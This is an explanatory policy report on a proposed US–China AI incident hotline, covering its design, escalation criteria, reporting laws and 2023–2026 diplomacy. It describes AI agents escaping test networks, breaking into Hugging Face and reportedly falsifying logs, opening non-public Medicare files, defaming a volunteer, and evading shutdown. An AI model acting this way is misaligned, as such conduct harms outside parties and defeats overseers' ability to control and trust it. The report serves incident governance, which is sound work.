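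In Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, Shugart said the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China does not. Predictable drones are less likely to cause an accident, regardless of which countries have signed. He expects the rules to help less in a full-blown crisis, when either side might set them aside. His study also describes the India–China border, where agreements restricting weapons failed to prevent deadly clashes in 2020. The soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of guns, so the agreements may still have saved lives.

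### An accidents agreement for AI

Ruhl's 2024 proposal covers civilian models as well as weapons. He suggests an AI Incidents Measures Agreement, modelled on the accidents agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1971. The table adapts each of the 1971 duties to AI. The advance notices in the last row are Ruhl's own suggestion, and the other two rows show how the same pattern might continue.

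| Duty in the 1971 agreement | Possible AI version |
|---|---|
| Report an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation | Report an AI system that is acting without authority and may cause serious harm in the other country |
| Report unidentified objects on missile warning systems, or interference with those systems | Report unexplained AI activity in military warning or command networks |
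| Announce missile launches in the other country's direction | Announce major training runs and the deployment of new AI-enabled military systems |

The comparison in the last row is the weakest because a training run, unlike a missile launch, is hard to see from abroad. A government could therefore announce routine runs and leave out an important one. It may not even know about every run. When Ruhl wrote, American companies had to report large training runs to their own government, but that requirement ended when the Biden order was revoked.

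It might therefore be better to leave a clause on advance notice for a treaty with inspections. The duties to report accidents could stand alone, as they mostly did in 1971, because they cover information that a government already has some reason to share.

### The IAPS channel

In July 2026 Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), published recommendations for a US–China channel. They think the existing lines are too slow and too exposed to politics. They also say that the people who answer those lines lack the expertise to judge what an AI incident means, and that the two governments have no shared definitions or procedures for such incidents.

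The proposed channel would be bilateral, voluntary and run by civilian agencies. Regular non-emergency exchanges would keep the staff in practice. The governments would formally recognise the channel and provide for its renewal, so that it had a budget and did not depend on a good relationship between two officials. It would start small, with room to add tasks or countries later.

The channel would work in three tiers, each with its own rules for when and how to use it. Elmgren and Koh base their framework on distinctions drawn by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. In NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, the Forum describes information sharing as a continuous exchange of safety knowledge for learning and prevention. Incident reporting is formally notifying a designated authority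 that a qualifying event has occurred, and incident response is dealing with that event.

The hospital case would involve all three activities. Months earlier, A and B might have discussed how agents get out of test networks. The escape would call for a formal notice, and shutting down the servers would be part of the response. Separating these activities means a duty officer doesn't have to treat every technical note as an emergency. Elmgren and Koh prefer "notification" to "reporting" because "reporting" sounds like something a regulator demands.

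They would limit the channel to factual, technical information about shared risks, such as malfunctions and thefts by third parties. Governments would have to argue elsewhere about who ordered an attack. This should protect the channel from the disputes that have stopped communication on other lines, but the limit is hard to apply in the first hours of an incident. When B's official sees the hospital's records disappear, she does not yet know whether the cause is an accident or an attack. If the rules prevent her from asking, the channel fails when B most needs it. A workable version might let her ask for facts about the traffic without accusing anyone.

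Elmgren and Koh expect that China may demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Carnegie Endowment (2026) urges Washington to reject any exchange of advanced chips for Chinese safety promises. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection against such demands is for both governments to want the channel for their own reasons. They see signs of this in China's 2025 national emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and in the Trump administration's tighter oversight of frontier models after Anthropic decided to release its Mythos model only to a limited group.

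### From a line to a standing dialogue

In September 2026 IAPS published a broader plan. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent body with four functions:

- agreeing on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- routinely sharing information about risks, incidents and domestic rules
- setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents
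- consulting after an incident to review what happened

The plan takes the US–China maritime talks as its model because those talks have regular meetings, a narrow subject and practical value for both sides. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and specialists in civilian and military cybersecurity. The plan would start in phases.

The main addition to the earlier proposal is a review after an incident. After the 2001 collision off Hainan, the United States and China held a special maritime meeting to discuss how to avoid another. AI engineers from both sides could likewise discuss how to prevent another agent from escaping, once the emergency was over. A review might also correct a false account that one side had passed on in good faith.

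The U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to a dialogue on AI the same month (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian non-profit, advised the two governments to develop "a habit of talking" before they need one. Kelly had already done preparatory work in Shanghai and Beijing with Mark Beall, the president of the AI Policy Network, where they tested ideas and looked for common ground (Kelly and Beall, *Ahead of Beijing*). On the Chinese side, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the governments had gone more than two years without official AI talks, and argued for practical cooperation alongside competition.

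Supporters of a US–China dialogue on AI disagree about where it should lead. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* proposes a working group that starts with easy exchanges of information and moves on to "genuine technical and political cooperation". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends only frequent contact between government experts, without bargaining. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* accepts crisis channels but warns that talks could gradually move toward enforceable limits, as they did before the Washington Naval Treaty.

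ChinaTalk hopes a voluntary channel will grow into something close to what R Street fears. The channel does not commit either country to anything more, and a treaty would need separate consent. But R Street is right that the channel and a treaty are connected, because officials who have spent years agreeing on definitions would find a treaty easier to write.

### Who should answer

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead for the United States, since it already runs the American end of the link between the nuclear risk reduction centres. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models under agreements with major developers, would provide technical expertise. They imagine an AI Risk Reduction Center with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI. China's foreign ministry would be the State Department's counterpart, supported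 by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator.

The first official talks, in 2024, show a risk of this arrangement. The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted to talk about export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Rush Doshi, who led the negotiations for the Biden administration, told Mint (*US and China pursue guardrails to stop AI rivalry*) that a serious Chinese delegation would probably have given leading roles to the people who knew the technology best. Elmgren and Koh mention the CAC as an alternative lead, which would partly solve this problem.

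Direct contact between experts would also save time. Suppose each handover of a message takes 20 minutes. A warning that goes from the laboratory to CAISI, the State Department, the Chinese foreign ministry, the CAC and then a hospital involves five handovers, or 100 minutes. If CAISI is allowed to write to the CAC directly and copy in the diplomats, the warning involves three handovers, or 60 minutes.

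Neither the United States nor China appears to have a strong enough technical agency for a hotline yet. Lee and Hedlin report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that CAISI, now called CAISSI, has an annual budget of $15 million, while Britain's AI Security Institute has nearly $90 million. In China, several ministries and agencies share authority over AI, and many of the best technical people work at private institutes that cannot demand a company's internal records. Companies in both countries also do not yet give their governments the information that a hotline would carry, so even an excellent connection would not help much in an incident.

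Technical staff cannot decide whether B retaliates, so the design also needs to include leaders. The 2013 American–Russian cyber links are a sensible model because senior officials join only if the crisis grows. Calls between leaders carry more authority, but they take longer to prepare and attract more attention. A leader may also know very little about what the agent is doing.

Elmgren and Koh choose civilian hosts because military contacts are especially likely to break down in a political dispute. But a civilian office may know nothing about a drone that has lost contact in the South China Sea. Godek and Elmgren would leave physical military systems to the existing defence channels, which they want the two countries to adapt to AI. This is reasonable, but the hospital case could involve both civilian and military offices. B's military cyber unit may be preparing a response while a civilian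 official is still reading A's explanation, so each government also needs a fast connection between its own offices.

### A new line or an old one

Ruhl is open to either using an existing hotline or building a new one. An existing line is cheaper, already has trained operators, and carries the authority of the leaders who set it up. But AI warnings sent over it would also be subject to its old procedures and to existing grievances between the governments. If China stopped answering the defence link because of a visit to Taiwan, AI warnings sent over that link would go unanswered too.

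A separate line might survive such a dispute, though Beijing could suspend it just as easily. It would also need its own staff, who might have little to do. A rogue AI agent might disrupt the network that carries warnings about it or read the messages, a danger specific to AI. The line should therefore not depend on the systems most likely to be under attack, and both governments need a way to confirm who sent each message.

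### Two countries or many

Elmgren and Koh propose a hotline that at first connects only the United States and China, because those countries lead in frontier AI and two parties can agree more quickly than twenty. But in Ruhl's example, the runaway system came from a third country, and a bilateral line would not reach its government. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, considers such measures from a multilateral perspective.

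Separate lines multiply quickly. If *n* countries each want a direct link with every other, they need

*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

links. Two countries need one, but ten need 45. A shared hub would need only ten connections. The hub would have to be trusted by all ten governments, however, and a company might hesitate to describe a weakness to so many of them at once. Starting with two countries and passing on general warnings to others seems the most practical order, provided that a third country's hospital does not have to wait for Washington and Beijing to agree.

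### When a message is believed

Suppose that officials in B think there is a 30 per cent chance that A attacked the hospital deliberately. A message then arrives that reads "this was an accident". With invented figures, say that an innocent government would send it 90 per cent of the time and an attacker 50 per cent of the time, since some attackers want the victim to know who did it. The chance of a deliberate attack is now

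(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.15 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 19 per cent

If attackers sent the message as often as innocent governments, the chance would stay at 30 per cent, however sincere the wording. Attackers have more reason to send it if they notice that B believes such messages, and innocent governments send it less often if they don't hear about their own accidents in time. If A's laboratories report only half their accidents in time, for example, A can send the message after at most half of them, which is no more often than an attacker does. Better reporting inside A therefore makes its messages more credible to B.

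Details that B can check widen the gap again. Suppose A also announces when the laboratory will cut the agent off, and the traffic stops on time. As in the earlier cyber example, the assumed chance of this is 60 per cent for an innocent government and 10 per cent for an attacker. The table shows B's updated estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack, given starting estimates of 30 per cent in a calm period and 70 per cent during a crisis.

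| What B receives | Calm period | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 70% |
| "This was an accident" | 19% | 56% |
| The same message, and the traffic stops on time | 4% | 18% |
| No message, though B expected one | 68% | 92% |

In a crisis, B still thinks an attack is more likely than not after receiving the bare message. The last row shows why an unreliable line can do harm. If A's officer just misses the call, B may take the silence as a sign of guilt. B should treat the silence as weaker evidence if it knows that A often doesn't answer.

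Horowitz and Scharre similarly conclude that other countries will believe a marking on an autonomous weapon only if the weapon's owner has strong reasons to be truthful and little to gain from lying. A could meet this standard by telling B about a second server that the agent has broken into and that B has not noticed, because an attacker would lose a useful foothold by revealing it. Small truthful reports in quiet years would also help, because B could check them and learn how honest A usually is.

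### Voice or template

A fixed form makes it easier to include details that B can check. The example below is an invented first report on the hospital case.

| Field | A's entry | Can B check it? |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | An agent left a company's test network at about 01:40 | Partly, from the time the traffic began |
| Who ordered it | Nobody; the company was running a safety test | No |
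| Where it is active | Addresses of 14 servers, three of them in B | Yes |
| What A is doing | The company will cut the agent off at 03:30 | Yes, at 03:30 |
| What A does not know | Whether the agent has left copies elsewhere | Partly, by searching its own networks |
| What A asks | Keep the hospital's logs and report any traffic after 03:30 | Not applicable |

The form also reduces translation errors, and the duty officer can see from an empty field what to ask for next. Elmgren and Koh suggest building a shared template from existing work, including the incident reporting framework of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Unofficial talks have prepared some of the vocabulary. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says it has held 14 rounds of discussions with the Brookings Institution since 2019 and that the two have produced three reports on AI terms.

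A form handles surprises poorly. An engineer in B may need to ask whether a strange file belongs to the agent, and a conversation could settle that in a minute. But calls require interpreters, and software can now imitate a caller's voice. The two sides could send a digitally signed form first, then open a call between the people it names.

### Protecting company secrets

The information that helps B contain the agent may also help B's companies or spies. A list of servers reveals little, but an explanation of how the agent got through the laboratory's defences could reveal both the agent's abilities and a weakness that the company has not yet fixed. A first notice could describe only what the agent does and how to block it, and the cause could follow once the company has fixed the weakness. Until then, B would sometimes lack useful information, for example if its own laboratories had the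 same weakness.

The United States might gain more than China from an honest exchange over a hotline, which may give China a reason to share little. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 AI companies and found that 60 per cent of the American ones published detailed information about new threats, while none of the Chinese ones did. China can therefore learn about many American incidents without a hotline.

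American companies might object for a different reason. They give CAISI access to their models under agreements, and may share less with it if they think it will pass the information to Beijing. Written limits on what CAISI can forward would help. So would giving companies the right to see a notice before CAISI sends it, with a short deadline so that lawyers cannot hold it up overnight.

Fear of blame also discourages reports. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) highlights the principle, in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Two governments could adopt the same rule for their notices. The rule should not protect A or the laboratory from claims for the damage, since the hospital's patients would reasonably expect compensation.

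### Disuse, speed and false comfort

Doshi says the basic question about a hotline is whether China will use it. Shugart thinks China treats military links as a reward for better American behaviour, even though they would be most useful at the worst moments. Chinese officials have more to lose by closing a civilian channel that carries regular traffic, and exchanging technical notices is a smaller step for them than a call between defence ministers. None of this guarantees an answer after a serious incident, but a written notice is useful to the receiving side even if nobody replies.

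Some incidents will also end before anyone can send a message. American and Chinese strategists have both described a future in which AI speeds up combat until people can no longer follow it. Horowitz and Scharre fear that a small accident could then grow into a catastrophe before humans intervened, and that wars would be harder to end. No duty officer can help in the first few seconds, so governments would have to set limits beforehand, for example by programming autonomous ships to fire only if another ship has fired first. The hotline would become useful minutes later, when commanders had to decide whether to send more forces.

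An escaped agent may leave more time for a call, because it could keep working for hours or days. But a call cannot restore a hospital's damaged records, and a government can put more effort into the channel than into the danger. A War on the Rocks article warns that negotiating a confidence-building measure may become an end in itself. The article still considers well-planned communication better than none, partly because a country that stops following agreed procedures gives others an early sign of trouble.

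Leaders could also take a working hotline as evidence that the risk is under control. A monthly test shows only that someone in Beijing answers a message from Washington. Officials in both countries would need other ways to find out whether laboratories in either country have closed the gaps in their test networks.

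## Which AI incidents to report to another government

Duty officers need a notification threshold to know when to use the hotline. The US–China agreement of September 2026 has no public list of triggers, and experts' suggestions differ widely. Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects the two governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. If an agent opened one private file abroad, a government would have to report it under Triolo's criterion but not under Chan's.

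A low reporting threshold catches early warnings but produces many reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate from health care that near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If AI had the 300-to-1 ratio and ten harmful incidents a year, a hotline that carried every near miss and harmful incident would receive about eight reports a day, and roughly one in 300 would describe actual harm. Duty officers would soon stop reading them closely. Each report could also reveal company secrets, and Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information.

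If the reporting threshold is high, governments won't use the hotline until the damage is done. In the hospital case, a rule that required deaths or large losses would exclude the agent's escape, even though a call at that point could still protect the hospital.

Vague rules also let companies decide that they have nothing to report. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers denied that defects were safety-related when the reporting rules were unclear. One carmaker later recalled cars for the same defects. Precise rules can have loopholes too. Some US states did not require companies to report thefts of encrypted data, and companies stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

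### A flowchart with eight criteria

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detailed threshold, based on the laws in place in April 2026. An assessor works through eight criteria in order and reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means governments need to act together, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

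| Criterion | Question | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a causal factor? | If no, discard |
| 2 | Is the AI system in scope? | If no, discard |
| 3 | Does the incident meet a condition for immediate escalation? | If yes, escalate |
| 4 | Is it part of a broader pattern? | If yes, assess the related incidents together |
| 5a | Has harm occurred in a recognised category? | If no, go to criterion 6 |
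| 5b | Has the harm reached Level 4 or 5? | If yes, escalate |
| 6 | Does its spread across borders require international coordination? | If yes, escalate, or alert in milder cases |
| 7 | Does irreversible harm have consequences in other countries? | If yes, escalate |
| 8 | Has a near miss revealed a weakness that other systems may share? | If yes, alert; if no, discard |

Under criterion 1, the assessor also records how confident the evidence makes them. A doubtful case stays in the process while others investigate it.

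Criterion 3 covers three situations:

- An AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The weights of a model that could greatly help wrongdoers have leaked, and nobody has confirmed that the leak is contained.
- The developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down a system or a network of agents.

None of these requires proof of harm. Gomez and colleagues borrowed the idea from the mandatory disease list in Annex 2 of the health regulations. They argue that early escalation makes sense when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage it causes.

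Criterion 4 lets assessors combine incidents that are too small to report separately if they share a cause and fall within a set period. The period is about 30 days if the incidents involve the same model or component, 60 days if different systems are used in a similar way or affect similar people, and 90 days if different models show the same harmful behaviour.

For criterion 5, the assessor looks for harm in ten categories, including physical injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. Each kind of harm gets a score on a five-level scale:

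- **Level 1, negligible:** little or no noticeable effect
- **Level 2, minor:** limited harm that is easy to put right
- **Level 3, substantial:** significant harm that requires intervention
- **Level 4, severe:** serious harm that may last
- **Level 5, catastrophic:** widespread and possibly irreversible harm, such as deaths or a major infrastructure failure

Under criterion 6, the assessor escalates an incident if harm is confirmed in two or more countries. If the harm is still spreading across borders, the assessor also escalates when containing it requires action abroad or when it is irreversible. Otherwise the result is an alert.

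Criterion 7 covers damage that has stopped spreading but cannot be undone, such as the permanent corruption of financial data that other countries depend on. The assessor asks whether people can stop the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore its data and weights, and repair the wider effects on society. In the first assessment, the assessor assumes the worst case that fits the evidence, because a government that plays down an incident too soon may lose its chance to act.

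A near miss leads to an alert under criterion 8 only if it could have caused Level 4 or 5 harm and the same failure might affect other developers or countries. This keeps most near misses off the hotline while still warning other laboratories about the worst ones. It is a sensible compromise, but someone has to judge how much harm a near miss could have caused.

Criterion 5b of the flowchart escalates all Level 4 harm before the assessor checks whether the harm crosses a border, so a country would report a severe accident to other governments even if it could handle the accident alone. This conflicts with Gomez and colleagues' aim of international action only where a national response is not enough. A shorter summary in the same work requires both severe harm and cross-border spread, which fits that aim better.

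### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to a discard.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude for espionage in several countries (2025) | Escalate | Level 4 harm to critical infrastructure |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people without consent (2026) | Escalate | A pattern of harm across borders |
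| An agent platform left a database exposed (2026) | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm (from 2025) | Escalate | A pattern of harm across borders, including deaths |
| An agent publicly defamed a software volunteer who had rejected its code (2026) | Alert | Similar agents could do worse |
| Indian police stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin (2025) | Discard | No confirmed link to AI |
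| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to select targets (2024) | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI did not alert police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada (2026) | Discard | AI not established as a cause |
| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign (2024–2026) | Escalate | Linked incidents across borders |
| A pro-Russian network planted false stories for AI models to learn from (from 2024) | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders |

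The method worked best for sudden, severe incidents with a clear cause, such as the espionage campaign. Harm that builds up gradually was harder to score, as with Grok's sexualised images, which peaked at about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues say in one place that this case met the severity test once they added the images together, and in another that it reached only Level 3 and escalated because it affected many countries. Duty officers in rival governments will probably disagree about the case too, since the method's designers describe it in two ways.

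The military case would have been the most severe of the ten. Gomez and colleagues do not exclude any field, but they follow the exclusions in existing laws, and the EU AI Act excludes military systems. They suggest referring such cases elsewhere. The United States and China could refer them to the defence link, which would then need its own threshold for AI incidents.

In the ricin case, confirmation that AI had helped with making the poison would have led to immediate escalation. No assessor had the evidence that could have confirmed this, because the suspect's chat history, if there was one, would be with the police and the AI company.

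These results illustrate how the criteria work but cannot show how often they would be right, because the designers chose and scored the incidents themselves, with plenty of time. The designers recommend trying the method in exercises with officials and developers.

### How rules based on developers' reports miss incidents

Gomez and Machado identify three patterns that lead to missed incidents when developers decide what to report (*When should an AI incident trigger an international response*).

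Many reporting rules require confirmed harm. A company may know that someone has copied its weights, but it is unlikely to see what the thief does with them. Under California's SB 53, a company must report the theft only if it results in death or injury, and by then the weights may be in several countries.

Rules also tend to treat each incident separately, so a thousand small harms may never reach the threshold. Adding them up creates another difficulty, because some harms never stop. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show signs of problems such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A rule that counted this as an incident would require a report every week. Gomez and colleagues propose that companies instead report unusual increases, as banks do with fraud.

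Third, legal definitions can be hard to apply quickly. Under the EU AI Act, one kind of serious incident is an infringement of obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, which an engineer cannot quickly determine while responding to an incident. SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk is much clearer (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), but it leaves out many serious incidents. The EU's rules on technology failures at banks are a useful compromise. Their tests include whether a failure affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours, or reaches two or more member states. A hotline could use similar thresholds for harm that has already occurred, along with a short list of events to report before any harm is confirmed.

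### What companies must tell their own governments

A government can report only the incidents it knows about, and the public is unlikely to tell it about those it has missed. Wei and Heim cite a European poll of consumers who had reported a faulty product, in which 81 per cent told the shop or service provider and only 10 per cent told a government agency. Officials therefore depend heavily on reports from companies. The table compares the main reporting duties as of December 2026.

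| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same kinds of incident; the code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches | The AI Office | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
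| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Weight theft or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by its model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents, on lines similar to California's | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
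| China's generative AI rules, from August 2023 | Companies that offer AI services | Illegal content | The relevant authorities | No fixed number of hours |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules, from November 2025 | Organisations that run networks | Serious incidents on their own networks | Regulators or police | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others |

Article 73 probably has little effect yet. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes that took effect on 27 July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months, depending on the type of system. When the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* appeared, the European Commission had not issued final guidance on Article 73. The Commission published a reporting template for the most capable general-purpose models in November 2025.

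For frontier models, the duty to report to the AI Office matters more. The deadlines come from the voluntary code of practice, but the Act itself requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. The 2026 changes also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A foreign government asking about such a system could call one office instead of 27 national authorities.

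The American reports go to state officials. California may pass them to the federal government, but the law does not require it to. A warning could therefore meet every legal deadline and still not reach the State Department, which would probably host a US–China channel.

China's deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents are by far the shortest, but they mainly help officials learn about attacks on networks in China. A Chinese hospital disrupted by a foreign AI agent would have to report it quickly. It is less clear whether a Chinese laboratory would have to report an agent that had broken into a hospital abroad while the laboratory's own network was working normally.

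None of these laws gives a foreign government a right to the reports. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI law that required companies to report a near miss as an event in its own right.

Voluntary reporting could help. Wei and Heim describe a system for American aviation that has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it and removes the reporters' names, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use a report to punish the person who filed it. A similar scheme for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. AI developers may also be reluctant to join, because they compete closely and already share little about their models.

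### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026 show how the criteria would have applied. The first was the break-in at Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and then moved to contain them.

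The second incident began earlier, in June, when an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

The table shows how the criteria apply to each incident as of the day OpenAI discovered it. Some answers are uncertain because they depend on details that are not public.

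| Criterion | Hugging Face, on 20 July | Medicare portal, in August |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI as a cause | Yes | Yes |
| 2. In scope | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Probably yes; OpenAI had not yet contained its agents | Probably no, if the agent was no longer running |
| 4. Part of a pattern | No; nobody had linked it to the June incident | Yes, with Hugging Face |
| 5a. Recognised harm | Probably yes | Yes, to privacy |
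| 5b. Level 4 or 5 | Probably no | Probably no, but it depends on the files |
| 6. Cross-border coordination | No confirmed harm in a second country | Not alone; yes if assessed with Hugging Face |
| 7. Irreversible harm with effects abroad | None known | None known |
| 8. Near miss | Yes; similar agents could do worse elsewhere | Yes, for the same reason |
| **Result** | **Escalate** | **Alert alone, escalate as part of a pattern** |

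If OpenAI had first confirmed that it had stopped the agents, criterion 3 would not have applied and the Hugging Face result would probably have dropped to an alert. A company could therefore avoid escalation by containing an incident before reporting it. That incentive is good if containment takes an hour, but if it takes a week, the company has a reason to delay its report that long.

The Medicare incident would be easy to underrate because criterion 6 counts the countries where harm occurred. The harm was in Australia and the developer was in the United States, so it counts as a one-country incident. The hospital case would have the same problem if the damage fell below Level 4. A hotline needs an additional rule for harm that starts in one country and occurs in another, since the victim's government may otherwise suspect an attack. The two incidents can be combined to avoid underrating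 them, because both involved agents that entered outside systems and they happened less than 60 days apart, but nobody could have done this in July, when the June incident was still unknown.

It is also uncertain whether the domestic laws would have produced a report. The agents reportedly falsified logs at Hugging Face, which might count as deceiving the developer under SB 53. However, the law covers deception only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and it excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. If SB 53 did apply, OpenAI had until 4 August to report. New York's 72-hour deadline, had it been in force, would have fallen on 23 July. The EU code's five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July, if the code covered the models involved.

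No law in the table clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia about the portal. OpenAI discovered the incident sometime in August and waited between 10 and 40 days to warn Australia. A 15-day limit would have led to an earlier warning only if OpenAI had discovered the incident before 26 August, while a 72-hour limit would have done so whatever the discovery date.

If companies had been required to report incidents within a day of discovery, and the US government had passed each notice on a day later, other governments would have heard about OpenAI's role at Hugging Face by 22 July, 11 days after the attack began. OpenAI itself didn't know for the first nine of those days. Australia would have heard by 2 September at the latest, but at least a month of that delay also came before the discovery. Regular checks of which outside systems a laboratory's agents had entered would probably have saved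 more time than a shorter deadline.

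## The US–China AI incident channel, 2023–December 2026

On 25 September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel to tell each other about AI incidents. Their leaders had first agreed to talk about AI nearly three years earlier. The two governments held few talks in between, and each described most of the results in only a sentence or two in its accounts of the meetings.

### One round of talks and one shared sentence, 2023–2024

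Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023 and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. They also restored military contacts, so AI was one part of a wider effort to repair relations.

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials discussed AI's risks and global governance, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report. The delegations were poorly matched, since the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the two governments also wanted different things. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States and treated the talks as a specialised way to manage risk. China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much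 like earlier talks on climate change, and gave its science ministry and internet regulator only supporting roles. If Beijing values AI talks mainly for their effect on the relationship, it has less reason to continue them when relations are bad.

The two governments did not hold a second round under Biden, but when he and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently. Both governments published accounts of the meeting that include the agreement on nuclear weapons. The American account, the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), also includes Biden's complaint about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure.

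The Lima statement is a political commitment, and neither side can check whether the other keeps it. It also does not define human control. An officer who has two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is arguably in control, but may be exercising little judgment. Still, both governments endorsed the same idea, which they did not do after a similar conversation two years later.

### From Mythos to Manhattan, 2026

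In spring 2026 the American company Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to only a limited group, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A criminal group with a stolen copy could have attacked either country. The Trump administration, which had not continued Biden's AI talks, tightened its oversight of frontier models.

President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed that their governments would start a dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). American officials also promised a protocol for keeping powerful models away from non-state groups, but the published September texts do not mention one.

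A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was hopeful about the May summit, saying it had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were less sure that the new consultation channels would lead to much. When news of a planned AI dialogue came out in July, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted it because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026). They also expected the United States to tighten its technology controls further, which it did in November.

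The proposal for an incident channel came out of trade talks. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He presented this as a means of communication, not a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment, the subject China most wanted to reopen.

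China did not immediately accept the American proposal. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up, but China's state news agency, Xinhua, did not mention the proposal in its account. The two sides agreed to meet again about AI but did not set a date, place or format.

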